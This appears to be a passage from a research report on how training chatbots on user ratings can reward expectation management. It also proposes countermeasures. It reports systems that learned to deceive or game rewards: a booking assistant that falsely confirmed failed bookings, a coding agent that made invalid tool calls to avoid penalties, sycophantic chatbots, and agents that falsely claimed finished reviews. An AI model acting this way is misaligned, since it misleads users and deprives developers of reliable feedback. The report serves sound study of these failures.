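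If training does credit later sessions, it usually multiplies their rewards by the discount factor γ once for each session of delay. With γ = 0.9, the promise is worth 0.3 − 0.18 − 0.162 = −0.042, so training discourages it. With γ = 0.8, it is worth 0.3 − 0.16 − 0.128 = 0.012, so training slightly encourages it.

Looking further ahead only partly solves the problem, because it also rewards slower kinds of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first step, so the system loses 100 points, but each later step earns 100 points because Bob has changed. A system that counts only one or two steps leaves Bob alone, while one that counts three or more scores higher by influencing him.

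Something similar could happen with expectations. Suppose k is −0.3 and a user's first session sets what she expects from later ones. Making the first session one point worse lowers its reward by 1.3 points but adds 0.3 to each later session. Over five later sessions that adds 1.5, for a net gain of 0.2, so training that counted all six sessions together would reward a poor first impression. In practice, this scheme would probably fail, because many users would leave after a bad first session and the rest would revise their expectations after a good second one. The example still shows how a longer horizon can remove one bad incentive and create another. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all such incentives.

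A system's planning horizon is also hard to determine. Carroll and colleagues discuss the video recommender that YouTube used in 2016, which chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on everything that happens afterwards. They show that, with repeated retraining and accurate predictions, such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session. The same applies to a dialogue system that picks each reply by its predicted effect on the final rating, so the greeting is still rewarded for its effect on that rating even if the system is trained one reply at a time.

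Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show another way that later rewards can influence what a system learns. They distinguish between an absent incentive and a hidden one, where a behaviour would increase reward but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. In one test, a very simple learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, which lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next step. Learners trained only on immediate reward almost never learned to cooperate, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large groups, although each still trained only on immediate reward.

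A company has built an outer loop of this kind if it trains several policies on single-session ratings and each month keeps the one with the best figures. The monthly figures include returning users, so they reflect how earlier sessions changed people's expectations.

Even without an outer loop, another simple learning method settled into cooperating in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues explain that when a learner that tends to repeat its choices cooperates, it has usually cooperated the time before as well, so it credits the current choice with a reward that the previous one earned. Similarly, if a chatbot always opened modestly, its earlier openings would have lowered returning users' expectations, and the current opening could get credit for that effect. The learners in these experiments were tiny, and one had only a single adjustable number, so the results show that the mechanism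 exists but not how strong it would be in a chatbot.

### Where honest expectation-setting ends

Arguably, a policy that learns to manage expectations helps users, provided that ratings reward honesty. People with accurate expectations waste less time on requests a system can't handle, and they know when to check its answers. Morabito and colleagues argue that honest marketing also makes a model more likely to exceed expectations than marketing based on its best benchmark results.

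But ratings don't reward honesty as such. Suppose advertising has led users to expect 4 from a service worth 3. With k at −0.3, they rate it 2.7. An accurate warning that lowers their expectation to 3 raises the rating to 3, and a false one that lowers it to 2 raises the rating to 3.3. The rating keeps rising at the same rate as expectations fall below the service's true quality, so the policy has no incentive to stop at an accurate warning. With k at 0.3, the same users give 3.3 without a warning, and an accurate one lowers the rating to 3. Training would then remove the warning, even though accurate expectations serve users.

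Carroll and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. In their model, a person's evaluations depend on a "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, preferences and moods, and which a system can change. Someone then has to decide which state the evaluation should come from. A rating at the end of a conversation comes from the state the conversation has left the user in. Carroll and colleagues regard the usual way of training language models on human feedback as similar to this, and warn that it leaves a system free to influence the users who judge it, because it ignores their earlier views.

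They also suggest an alternative for beliefs, which is to judge a system by how people would evaluate it if their beliefs were correct. In the formula, a user with correct beliefs expects what she gets, so e = q and R = q. The policy's claims then can't raise the reward, which depends only on the quality of the service. This is the right target, but calculating it requires knowing q, which the rating was supposed to measure. The idea is more practical for narrow claims. A developer may not know how good a conversation was, but can count how often refund requests succeed and compare that with what the policy tells users.

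A simpler rule, forbidding the policy to influence expectations at all, would also forbid the accurate warning in the example above. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, and a silent system would leave users with the false expectation that advertising gave them. Their most cautious proposal permits influence only if every version of the user that the system could bring about would prefer it to inaction. This would rule out a falsely modest claim, because a user who knew the truth would object. But it could also rule out an honest warning if just one overconfident user considered warnings a waste of time, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings the rule would permit only inaction.

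If a system misses about one request in ten, the warning "I miss about one request in ten" helps users decide what to check, even if training produced it only because it raised ratings. But a policy could still mislead users with this true average, depending on where it gives the warning. If the system misses one refund request in three and hardly ever gets opening hours wrong, the warning understates the risk before a refund request and overstates it before a question about opening hours.

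A falsely modest claim can harm users, even if it pleasantly surprises some of them. Suppose a chatbot finds a suitable flight nine times in ten but tells users that it will be lucky to find one. Those who stay are delighted, and only they are likely to leave a rating. Others may ring the airline and wait half an hour, or accept a worse flight that they have already seen. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a bot could say it is still learning, which is a borderline case. The claim is true if developers are still training the system and false if they have stopped changing it, but either way it gives users little idea of how well the system works today. They also propose that a bot which misunderstands a question could mention that earlier users had meant different things by it. This is fine if earlier users did, but the policy would be making it up if it had no record of them.

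A confident promise should be judged mainly by how often it comes true. "I'll get you that refund" is useful to a customer if the system nearly always succeeds, but harmful if it succeeds only half the time, because she may stop looking for other ways to get her money back. But some promises make themselves more likely to come true. A fitness coach who tells a client "you'll feel better after this" may get her to exercise, after which she does feel better. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, an automated trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to work out, and she objects to the nudge beforehand but approves of it afterwards. They gave this example the same states, probabilities and rewards as the one in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, yet most people would judge the two cases differently. If so, a rule based only on how a person's evaluations change can't distinguish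 a good coach from a manipulator, and it would also have to consider what the influence is about.

A system can steer users towards easy tasks without making any claim. A chatbot that can't issue refunds should say so and name someone who can. A chatbot that could handle a difficult refund but offers to look up the opening hours instead protects its ratings and leaves the customer worse off. Suppose 80 users have easy requests and rate the service 4.5, and 20 have hard ones and rate it 2.5. The average is 4.1. If the system deters half of the users with hard requests and they leave without rating it, the average rises to 4.28, although nobody has received better service. If training ignores unrated conversations, it discourages honest attempts at hard requests, which score below average, and doesn't penalise the evasions.

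Krueger and colleagues observed something comparable in a simulated news recommender, which could become more accurate either by predicting users better or by changing who used it. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. They had programmed the simulated users to drift away from a service that didn't show them what they liked, so the result isn't evidence of how readily real users would leave. But it shows that a system's measured performance can rise while the system serves fewer kinds of people.

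A policy can also exploit the timing of a rating request, and it can do so without misleading the user. NJFun always asked at the end of the call. A policy that could choose the moment might learn to ask just after it had found a flight and before it tried to book a seat. If users would give 4.5 at that moment and 3.5 at the end, asking early raises the rating by a full point, more than any claim in the worked example. The user answers sincerely, but the developer is misled if they read a rating of the conversation's best moment as a rating of the whole.

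## Has a trained system been seen to do this?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case of a dialogue policy learning from users' ratings to change what it told them about its own abilities or chances of success. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to compare a policy's statements about itself before and after training on ratings, and show that the new statements raised ratings by changing what users expected. Several studies come close to providing part of this evidence, but they mostly show systems that learned to please users or hide failures. None of the studies that trained a system measured real users' expectations.

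### Three explanations for a higher rating

When a policy learns a new phrase and its ratings rise, the phrase may have changed the expectation users compared the service with, which alters e in the earlier formula, R = q + k(e − q). It may have hidden a failure, so that users thought the service was better than it was, which raises q as they perceive it. Or it may have flattered users into giving higher ratings whatever service they got, which adds points that the formula leaves out.

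An experimenter could separate these by deleting the phrase from a random half of conversations. Just before the system attempts the task, users would predict how well it would do. Before rating it, they would all learn what it had really done, for instance by checking whether the airline has a booking in their name.

| Explanation | Does the phrase change users' forecasts? | Does it still raise ratings once users know the outcome? |
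|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No | Yes |
| Hidden failure | No, because it comes after the attempt | No |
| Changed expectation | Yes | Yes |

A phrase like "Great choice, I'll find you the perfect flight" can both compliment the user and make a promise, so the experimenter would have to test the two halves separately. Making a forecast might also affect how people rate, so the experiment would also need a group that doesn't make one.

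### Raters and reward models dislike hesitation

The best evidence on how training treats a model's statements about itself concerns the confidence it expresses in its answers. The reward model used in training usually learns from annotators' choices between replies. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a public reward model to score different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

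The annotators' own choices were less lopsided. In the datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. Hedges were about 12% more common among rejected replies and expressions of certainty about 8% more common, so by these counts annotators disliked the two almost equally. Zhou and colleagues conclude instead that annotators are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. The counts also don't adjust for the possibility that hedged answers are wrong more often.

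*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of replies that were identical except for a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even for replies that annotators had rejected. A policy trained on such a reward could increase it by expressing more confidence, whether or not its answers improved.

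It is less clear how much this changes the trained model. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Their results for Mistral 7B, a small language model, mostly fit this. But for Llama 3 8B, a similar model, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons because the model got more answers right.

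Training still seems to have raised stated confidence slightly. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Calculated on that assumption, average confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. On school maths problems that Llama solved step by step, it rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

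These results are fairly close to the behaviour in question, because a system that sounds sure of an answer implies that it is likely to be right, and people act on that. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard trivia questions. People chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time after a confident or plain opening, and to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

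However, annotators comparing two replies are not users rating a service, and they may mark hedges down for reasons other than a lowered expectation, such as finding them tiresome or taking them as a sign that the answer is wrong. If annotators stopped penalising hedged correct answers once they were told which answers were correct, they had been using the hedge as a clue to accuracy. If they continued, their forecasts before seeing the answer would help show whether the cause was expectation or style.

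### A booking assistant that hid its failures

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on ratings from simulated users. In their booking experiment, one copy of Llama 3 8B was the assistant and another played the user, scoring the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.

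The users wanted to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event. The booking tool always returned an error, which the users could not see. They tended to give low scores when the assistant mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to stop mentioning it. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded. Other times it asked for more details as though it had not yet tried to book, or questioned the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

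Falsely confirming a booking clearly hides a failure, and the higher rating should disappear once the user checks with the airline. Questioning the plan is closer to expectation management because it changes the standard the user judges the system by. But it does this by changing what she wants from the system, not how well she thinks it will do. It resembles the earlier example of a chatbot that steers customers away from difficult refunds. The error message also ended with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have encouraged this tactic.

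After a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped making false confirmations but learned to talk users out of booking. Checking whether the assistant's statements are true would miss this, since it can discourage a user with a question about the weather, which needn't contain anything false.

The simulation rewarded dishonesty unusually well. The tool never worked, so the assistant couldn't earn a good rating by booking anything, and the users gave their ratings before a real traveller would have discovered the problem. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but this training was unstable and didn't clearly increase the harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether counting later ratings would have discouraged the false confirmations.

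In another of their experiments, simulated users described problems such as gambling or drinking. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in them and to treat the rest properly. This harmful flattery is unrelated to the model's claims about its abilities, but it shows that training on ratings can teach a model to treat different kinds of user differently. A model might therefore learn to boast only to users who reward boasting.

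A commercial system has also learned to avoid the consequences of likely failures. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on signals from real use. At first the company discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

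Cursor gives no figures for how often this happened, but its account suggests that Composer's behaviour had come to depend on its chances of success. A policy that promised more on easy tasks and less on hard ones would need the same ability. The broken calls hid failures from the training process, not from users. The clarifying questions may have affected users' expectations, but the penalty for bad edits is enough to explain them.

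### Hearts and thumbs from real users

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a test in which about six hundred users of Amazon's Alexa talked to each of two learned policies. The policies' average scores were 3.06 and 2.92, which did not differ significantly. The researchers suspected that users had come to expect more since an earlier test, and that this hurt the policy that took more risks. If so, expectations influenced which policy did better, but neither policy had caused those expectations to rise.

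The most detailed account of training on real users' reactions is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight this prediction had in the reward. The weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

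In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the chatbot with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the chatbot with no weight on hearts, and the one with the highest weight received 28% more. The smaller increase is uncertain because its p-value of .034 treats every prompt as independent, although the researchers randomly assigned users, who can each send many prompts. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

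The chatbots that earned more hearts became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the middle weight and to 2.8% with the highest. Both chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

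The goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of replies contained "bye" and earned hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Han and colleagues observed. The warmer tone is a more plausible explanation, especially since the largest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual chat, where the chatbot often has no task to complete.

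A warmer tone counts as flattery in the broad sense used here. The goodbyes are closer to the earlier example of a policy that chooses when to ask for a rating, because they imitate the moment when users tend to give hearts. Neither the tone nor the goodbyes show that the chatbot changed what users expected of it. Han and colleagues don't report how often each version made claims about its abilities. A short survey asking users in each group how well they expected the chatbot to handle their next request would have shown whether the groups' expectations differed.

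The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. This could also make a chatbot less likely to say that it can't do something. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores, but it may do little for a harmless statement such as "I can't check live train times".

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is better known and harder to interpret. The company released it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory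 and fresher data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. The thumbs data is therefore a plausible contributor, but the company did not report how much each change contributed. Training the same update without the thumbs reward would have isolated that reward's effect. Ratings from the small live test before release did not reveal the problem, because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, had felt that something was slightly off.

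OpenAI described this as flattery, and neither account mentions a change in what GPT-4o told users about its abilities. That might have changed too, since a model that praises every plan may also be quick to promise help with it. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave in conversations linked to delusions, scores flattery and misrepresentation of the chatbot's abilities separately. Comparing GPT-4o's scores before and after the update would show whether both rose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers a coding rule, usable on ordinary chat logs, that covers a chatbot's claims to have either abilities or limits that it doesn't have.

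*Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) describes a training method that uses expectations to improve replies. A simulated user compares each recommendation with what it expected, and the method rewrites replies that fall short. This is different from rewarding a system for lowering users' expectations.

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) describes something closer to a reward for low expectations. It reports that satisfaction was higher when a conversation started badly and recovered steadily than when it started well and became erratic, and it attributes the difference to expectations. But this doesn't show that a bad start raises satisfaction, because the conversations that started well also got worse. A fair test would compare the recoveries with conversations that were good throughout.

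### How accurately current models describe their abilities

Studies from 2026 found that models made many inaccurate claims about themselves. Such claims would be one sign that training had taught models to manage users' expectations, but the studies do not establish what caused them.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested chatbots for promises they can't keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a system that runs only when the user writes to it. They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises. With no tools and no information about their limits, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have already done the job in 45.9% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did so in 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies.

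These promises are the closest match in content to what a policy might learn from ratings. A user who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation still expects a reminder and has no reason to complain. A second rating the next day would show how much the first depended on not knowing the outcome. But the models' ignorance of their limits explains many of the promises at least as well as training does. When Tang and colleagues told the small models that they couldn't act after the conversation, failures in that setting fell by nearly half. The researchers also searched two public collections of chatbot logs for suitable requests and found none that passed their review. If users rarely ask chatbots for reminders, models can't have learned much from ratings about promising them.

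Models also overestimate their chances of success on tasks they are about to attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found this in every model tested, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on computer tasks from the description alone. On one set of tasks, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Estimates can still be far off after a task is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded, when the true rate was 22%.

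Yet models underestimate their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that they predicted their tasks would take four to seven times as long as they actually did, often giving minutes for work that took seconds. Such estimates would help a policy that gains from pleasant surprises, as optimistic forecasts would help one that gains from high expectations. A simpler explanation for both is that models have little information about their own performance. Their time estimates look much like estimates for a person doing the same work.

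Misleading reports of finished work are better documented. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model did not open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the model falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The false claims are stronger evidence than the omissions, since a reviewer who searches selectively may not think every unopened file is worth mentioning.

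Companies now look for hidden failures in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which report on testing and risks, include scores for false claims of completion. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. These measures don't cover what a model tells users to expect before it starts, when expectation management would mostly occur.

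None of these studies compared versions of a model that differed only in how much their training rewarded users' reactions. Meta had three such versions in the heart experiment. Giving each of them the 293 requests from *Empty Commitments* would show whether rewarding hearts more heavily leads a chatbot to make more promises it can't keep.

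## How can ratings be protected from these effects?

To protect ratings, developers can measure what users expect, hide which system is answering, put parts of the test beyond the policy's control, or reward something other than an immediate rating. None of these methods removes every effect, but developers can use them without waiting for a clear case of a policy learning to manage users' expectations.

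### Asking users before and after

Turunen, Hakulinen and colleagues, in *SUXES* (2009), describe a method for evaluating systems that use speech, alone or with other kinds of input. They adapted it from SERVQUAL, a marketing questionnaire about service quality. It has eight steps, in four phases:

1. Participants learn what the evaluation is for, answer questions about their age and experience with similar technology, and book a time for the test.
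2. A web page or video introduces the application without explaining how to use it, and participants fill in a questionnaire about their expectations.
3. Participants do a set of tasks and fill in a questionnaire about their experience.
4. Participants give opinions and comments.

The two questionnaires in the middle contain the same nine statements, on topics such as speed ("Speech input is quick to use"), pleasantness, errors, naturalness and future use. Before the test, participants mark the lowest quality they would accept and the highest they would want for each statement on a seven-step scale. Afterwards they mark the quality they perceived. Someone who marks 3 as acceptable, 6 as desired and later 5 as perceived has rated the service 2 points above their minimum and 1 point below their desired level.

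One of the example studies tested Travelman, a mobile phone route planner for Finnish public transport. The 38 participants entered addresses by speech, ordinary text entry and predictive text, with seven tasks for each method and a balanced order of methods. Speech performed better than predictive text, but participants were keener to use predictive text in future. Turunen and colleagues conclude that objective and subjective measures do not correlate, but one reversal among three methods is too little evidence to establish that. Still, a developer who looked only at the ratings might have dropped speech, the more efficient method.

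Participants in the Travelman study filled in the expectation questionnaire one to two weeks before the test, while those in the other example study, of a media centre, did so immediately beforehand. Turunen and colleagues saw no sign that the delay mattered, but the two studies tested different applications, so we can't conclude from them that the delay was harmless.

SUXES also measures something slightly different from expectation as defined here. Users mark the level they would accept and the level they would like, not the level they predict. A caller could want a 6, accept a 3 and predict a 2. To find out whether an advertisement had changed her beliefs, a developer would have to add a third mark for her prediction, which would lengthen an already long questionnaire. If Travelman's participants rated the application and its four kinds of input and output on all nine statements, they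 made 90 marks before touching the phone. The method also only reveals the influence of expectations, and removing that influence takes a further step.

### Correcting for the expectation

Morabito and colleagues recommend that any evaluation based on users' judgement should either hide the system's identity or measure expectations and correct for them. In the earlier formula, R = q + k(e − q), the correction is simple. Subtracting ke from the rating leaves

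R − ke = (1 − k)q

which depends only on the quality of the service. But developers have to estimate k. If their estimate is k̂, they are left with

R − k̂e = (1 − k)q + (k − k̂)e

If k is really 0.3 but developers estimate it at 0.5, the policy gains 0.2 in reward for each point by which it lowers expectations. The correction has then replaced an incentive to overpromise with an incentive to underpromise. Developers are likely to overestimate k if they rely on correlations, since people often expect more of systems that are in fact better. A single estimate will also be wrong for some users if k varies from task to task.

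The timing of the question is a bigger problem, because an expectation that users report before the first turn can't reflect the policy's later replies. Suppose a user expects 3 from a service worth 3, and a promise in one of the chatbot's replies then raises her expectation to 4. With k at 0.3, she gives a rating of 3.3. The correction uses her initial 3, so the extra 0.3 stays in the reward. If she has used the chatbot before, even her initial expectation partly reflects the same policy's earlier replies.

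Asking users about their expectations at the end captures the effect of the policy's claims, but by then the service has also influenced their answers. Suppose the service improves from 3 to 4 while users expect 3 throughout, and their ratings rise from 3 to 3.7. If the good result leads them to remember having expected 3.8, the correction subtracts 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which removes about a third of the 0.7-point gain.

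A developer could also interrupt the conversation after the chatbot's opening, before it attempts the task, to ask users what they expect. Their answers would reflect any effect of the greeting, but the interruption would annoy people and might change how they rate. It seems more sensible to do this in a small random sample of conversations, to find out whether a new policy has shifted expectations, than to build the answers into the reward.

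### Hiding the system's name

Hiding a system's identity, or blinding, prevents its reputation from affecting the rating. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between two models and see their names only after voting. Because the same person judges both models, the rater's strictness largely cancels out.

Voters still have expectations about chatbots in general. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes on models that stayed the same for many months, and concludes that people's standards have risen. If standards rise equally for both answers, the choice between them needn't change, although more voters may choose "both are bad". But higher standards would lower the score of a chatbot that users rate on its own.

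Blinding also fails if people can recognise a model by its style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the models had to keep their answers short and to 91.4% when they had to write in plain text. Shuffling the words of a response also made little difference, so word choice provides much of the evidence about which model wrote it.

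Some evaluators try to remove such clues. The protocol in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) strips out identifying formatting and style where possible. The classifier results suggest that this only partly hides which model wrote a response, and it may also remove a clear layout that users would have valued.

The classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled responses from each model, more than any voter has studied, so its accuracy doesn't show that people notice the same clues. Evaluators could test whether they do by asking voters to guess the model before revealing its name. Blinding probably works better between versions of one system, the comparison that matters most to a developer training a policy. Among four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

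A model may also give its name. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked unnamed models on Arena who they were. They identified 64 that companies were testing privately but could not identify 14 others. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, but a chatbot can still describe itself as unusually good at maths without naming itself. Blinding does little to stop a policy from learning to manage expectations during a conversation, because it controls only what users heard beforehand. It is also mostly limited to tests, since an airline's customers, for example, know whose chatbot they are using.

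### Putting the test beyond the policy's control

Several precautions concern the arrangement of the test:

| Precaution | Removes | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the order of systems | Practice and fatigue, on average | Carryover | Little, if people try several systems anyway |
| Compare only the first system each person tried | Carryover within the test | Experience from before the test | Half the ratings or more |
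| Use a fixed introduction | Claims in the policy's greeting | Claims later in the conversation | An opening that can't adapt to the user |
| Have someone else send the questionnaire, at a fixed time | Politeness to the system and its choice of moment | The user's general mood | Probably fewer replies |

A fixed introduction can protect a comparison between policies even if it is inaccurate. If it gives everyone the same expectation e, their ratings equal (1 − k)q + ke, where q is the quality of the service and k is the weight of the expectation. The better service then gets the higher rating as long as k is below 1. An accurate introduction is still better for users, so developers will have to rewrite it when the system improves. They shouldn't compare ratings from before and after the change, because the new text alone may shift them.

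The questionnaire should go to people who gave up as well as to people who finished. Otherwise a dialogue policy can raise its average rating by driving away users who have difficult requests. The questionnaire's wording and scale should stay the same, and it should not include example scores that could act as anchors.

### Checking what happened

Where there is a record of the outcome, developers can use it instead of users' opinions. An airline's database shows whether a booking exists, whatever the customer expected. Her expectations can still affect the outcome, for example by making her give up early, but they can't change how the developer scores it.

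Rewarding a dialogue policy for the share of all users it helps, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, removes the incentive to discourage users with hard requests. Suppose 80 users have easy requests, which all succeed, and 20 have hard ones, of which half succeed. Both rates are 90%. If the policy discourages all 20 from trying, the share of attempts that succeed rises to 100%, but the share of users helped falls to 80%.

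Task success doesn't measure whether the chatbot was slow or rude, and many tasks have no clear outcome to check. Morabito and colleagues argue that expectations can distort people's ratings of a model more than they affect the work people produce with it. This is a reason to grade the work, but grades can be unreliable too. In their study, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and human raters' grades was .48 for work done with Claude models and only .18 for work done with GPT models.

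Another option is to collect ratings only after users know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see the price and eight features, such as a television's resolution, for each of three products. The shopper had to ask for this information.

Researchers trained one version of a chatbot on judgements that a simulated shopper made at the end of the conversation. The other learned from judgements she made after also seeing a likely outcome, such as whether the television she bought had the resolution she needed. A language model generated these outcomes. Its predictions could be wrong, but as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't earn reward by distorting them.

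Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. Each decision scored −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

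| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two versions received almost equal immediate ratings (d = 0.05), but after the outcome their ratings differed by d = 0.79. People who used the first version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and a developer could not have detected this from their immediate ratings.

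The purchases were imaginary, and participants chose questions from a short menu and got prewritten answers, so the size of the effect may differ in a real shop. But the result gives good reason to doubt ratings that users give before they can check an answer. Asking about expectations only at the start can also miss false hopes like these, which came from claims the chatbot made during the conversation.

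Those claims were about the products rather than the chatbot's abilities, which limits what hindsight can fix. With time, a customer can learn that "yes, it has 8K resolution" was false. But if the chatbot says, with false modesty, "I'll be lucky to find you anything" and then finds her a good television, she may be just as pleased a month later, when she knows exactly how good it is. Hindsight ratings therefore protect against hidden failures better than against changed expectations. They also arrive late, and only from people who come back to give them, unless a developer simulates the outcomes and accepts the resulting errors.

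### An audit with fixed answers

A developer can measure how much a policy could gain from claims about itself by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the claims. An audit might start with 200 finished conversations, some successful and some not, and make four copies of each. One copy is unchanged, and the others begin with a modest claim ("I'm still learning"), a boast ("I'm excellent at this") or a neutral remark of similar length. Comparing the neutral copies with the unchanged ones shows whether adding any sentence changes the score, and comparing the copies containing claims with the unchanged ones shows whether a claim raises or lowers it.

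The developer then needs to compare this effect with another, such as the change in score from correcting a real mistake in each failed conversation. If the boast adds 0.3 points and the correction adds 0.5, boasting raises the score three fifths as much as fixing a mistake, and it is far easier for the policy to learn.

Running this test on a reward model takes little time and no users, since the same model can score all four copies. Leng and colleagues ran a similar test, changing only the confidence score attached to a reply, and the reward models they tested would have failed. Testing users takes more work because each person should see only one version. The answers should also be written in advance, as in the shopping study, because a live chatbot would answer everyone differently. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would take about 390 people per version.

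Both users' ratings and the reward model's scores are worth auditing for the effect of boasts. If a boast raises users' ratings but not the reward model's scores, training won't encourage the chatbot to boast until the developer retrains the reward model on those ratings. If boasts raise the reward model's scores but users don't like them, training will produce a chatbot that boasts anyway.

A true warning may deserve credit, so a perfect result isn't always zero. But a reward model that reads only the transcript must give "I miss about one request in ten" the same score whether or not it is true. To reward the warning only when it is true, the model would also need the system's measured success rate.

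The audit covers only the claims that someone thought to test, so it helps to take those claims from the policy's conversations before and after training. Reading a model judge's explanations can't replace the audit. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) argues that such judges use superficial cues without mentioning them.

### Would model judges do better than users?

Replacing users with language models that score conversations would remove some of these effects. A model can score each conversation separately, so the previous one doesn't influence the score, and it doesn't get tired. But information about the source of an answer can affect a model's scores as much as a person's.

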